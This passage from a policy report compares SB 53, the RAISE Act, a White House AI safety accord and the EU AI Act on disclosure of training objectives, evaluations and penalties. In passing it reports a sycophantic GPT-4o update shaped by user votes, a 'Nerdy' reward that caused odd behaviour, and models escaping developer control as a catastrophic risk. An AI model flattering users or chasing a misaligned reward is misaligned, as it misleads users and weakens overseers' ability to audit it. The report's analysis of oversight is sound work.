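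In SB 53, "catastrophic" refers only to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through routes such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Tests for flattery, bias or dishonesty in ordinary conversations are not covered unless they bear on one of those dangers.

California's computing-power threshold may exclude more models than legislators expected as companies learn to train better models with less computing power. The developer of a highly capable model that fell below the threshold would not have to publish a report on it. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should go out of date later.

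The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a trivial share for the largest. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That exception would probably protect a company that wrongly believed its graders couldn't see a model's reasoning. This seems fair, but it also weakens the company's incentive to check what its graders can see.

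### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Under that agreement, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have not yet filed anything under it.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million.

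That bill would also have made developers record their tests in enough detail for other people to repeat them. Only two of the 13 companies in the index had made this possible for their capability tests. The amended law instead follows California's approach of published summaries. Like SB 53, it doesn't require developers to disclose what they trained their models to do.

### The White House accord

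The US government has no equivalent law, and the administration prefers working with companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

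The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
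| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls; try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The external auditors are the most promising part, since neither California nor New York requires companies to hire any. But the auditors are scheduled to start a month before the standards are due. They will audit each company against internal standards it wrote itself, so two companies could both pass while meeting very different standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments includes publishing their findings.

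None of them mentions training objectives or particular evaluations either. An auditor could still ask to see the reward as part of monitoring "model safety", but the company could reply that the reward isn't part of the agreed controls. Much will depend on the contracts, which companies will negotiate with the auditors they pay.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. Bad publicity is the main sanction, and it is a weak one for work that nobody outside the company will see. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the voluntary accord into binding rules.

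The signatories' public record doesn't suggest that they would disclose much voluntarily. Nvidia declined to take part in the transparency index. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46, and xAI tied for last place. Meta signed the accord but refused to sign the EU's Code, which may well be because the Code spells out its duties in far more detail.

### What each would have revealed

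| | Training objectives | Evaluations | Who sees them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | What the model is designed to optimise for, and why | Methods and results, for models with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
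| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing | Much the same as California | The public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Nothing in the dated commitments | Left to the companies and their auditors | The company, its board and its auditor | None |

No jurisdiction requires companies to publish what they reward their models for. Overseers seeking that information have to rely on EU law, while California law gives the public more access to test results.

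None of these rules would probably have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o. In Europe, OpenAI would have had to add user votes to its description of what the model optimised for, but the AI Office would have needed to request the form in the few days between launch and withdrawal. Under SB 53, flattery wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have argued that an update too subtle to announce wasn't a substantial change. An auditor hired under the accord might have noticed that no release test measured sycophancy, if the company's own standards had called for such a test.

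The laws would be more useful for a fault that lasted longer. The "Nerdy" reward, which caused the goblins, affected several models over at least four months, long enough for an official to request two versions of the form and ask about the difference. But the form would have had to mention the reward, and a reward for one optional personality would be an obvious thing to cut from a 400-word description of the whole training process.

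### The case for secrecy

Companies have become more willing to say when they are withholding information. In the 2025 index, 27 of Anthropic's 100 answers are a standard statement that the information is proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't disclose the answers to 33 of the questions.

Google gave more specific reasons. It worried that details of the training data would help someone poison it by planting harmful examples. It also wrote that figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially when combined with the architecture and a summary of the training data.

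This argument has some force, because a competitor that knew how much a company spent on reinforcement learning, on which kinds of task and with which graders, would learn where to put its own money. The argument is weaker against disclosing a general statement of what a model is trained to do, which is all the index or Annex XI requires. It also doesn't rule out showing the information privately to a regulator or an auditor, as Casper and colleagues had suggested for sensitive details.

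Companies' own behaviour suggests that they sometimes apply the security argument too broadly. Eight of the 13 disclosed how they protect their model's parameters from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for keeping other things private. One would expect security to justify silence about theft protection more than about any other subject, yet both companies evidently found a level of detail that informed readers without helping thieves.

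People often cite IBM's score of 95 to argue that companies can be open without hurting their business. The score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, but little more. Granite 3.3 was a small model that cost about $10 million, and IBM advertises its openness to business customers. OpenAI has more to lose, and consumers rarely choose a chatbot because of its data sources. DeepSeek is a more relevant example, since it published R1's reward formula while competing directly with OpenAI. But it disclosed much less about rewards in its V4 report, which may mean it now thinks disclosure does more harm to its business.

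Companies also have a legal reason not to disclose, which they mention less often. Twelve companies published capability results at release, but only four published risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue over it. As with Reward Reports, this is a reason to expect little from voluntary disclosure. A law that requires disclosure makes it risky for companies to withhold results as well.

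### The burden of paperwork

Of the ten companies that the index team contacted but didn't score, one said its staff were too busy to prepare a report. Another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three top scorers also sell to businesses.

Disclosure is a burden for small developers. The index has 100 questions, and companies get four weeks to answer, with up to two more if needed. Some of the answers require several departments to agree on what to release. Developers also face the EU's form, California's framework and report, and soon New York's versions. Each has its own definitions, so a lawyer must work out which models fall under which rules.

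Writer and AI21 Labs scored much higher on disclosure than Google, Meta or OpenAI despite being far smaller, so size doesn't explain which companies disclose more. The laws' thresholds for revenue and computing power already exempt most small companies, and Annex XI lets a developer adjust how much detail it provides to the size and risk of its model.

The largest companies also seem to disclose only as much as they need to. The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid ranking near the bottom but see little benefit in ranking near the top. If so, a higher legal minimum would make them disclose more, but praise for the top-ranked companies probably wouldn't.

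Describing a reward takes little extra work, because a company that serves European customers already has to write down what its model is designed to optimise for. A lawyer could remove any trade secrets from those few hundred words and have them ready for the next system card in an afternoon. Checking whether the description is true would take more work.
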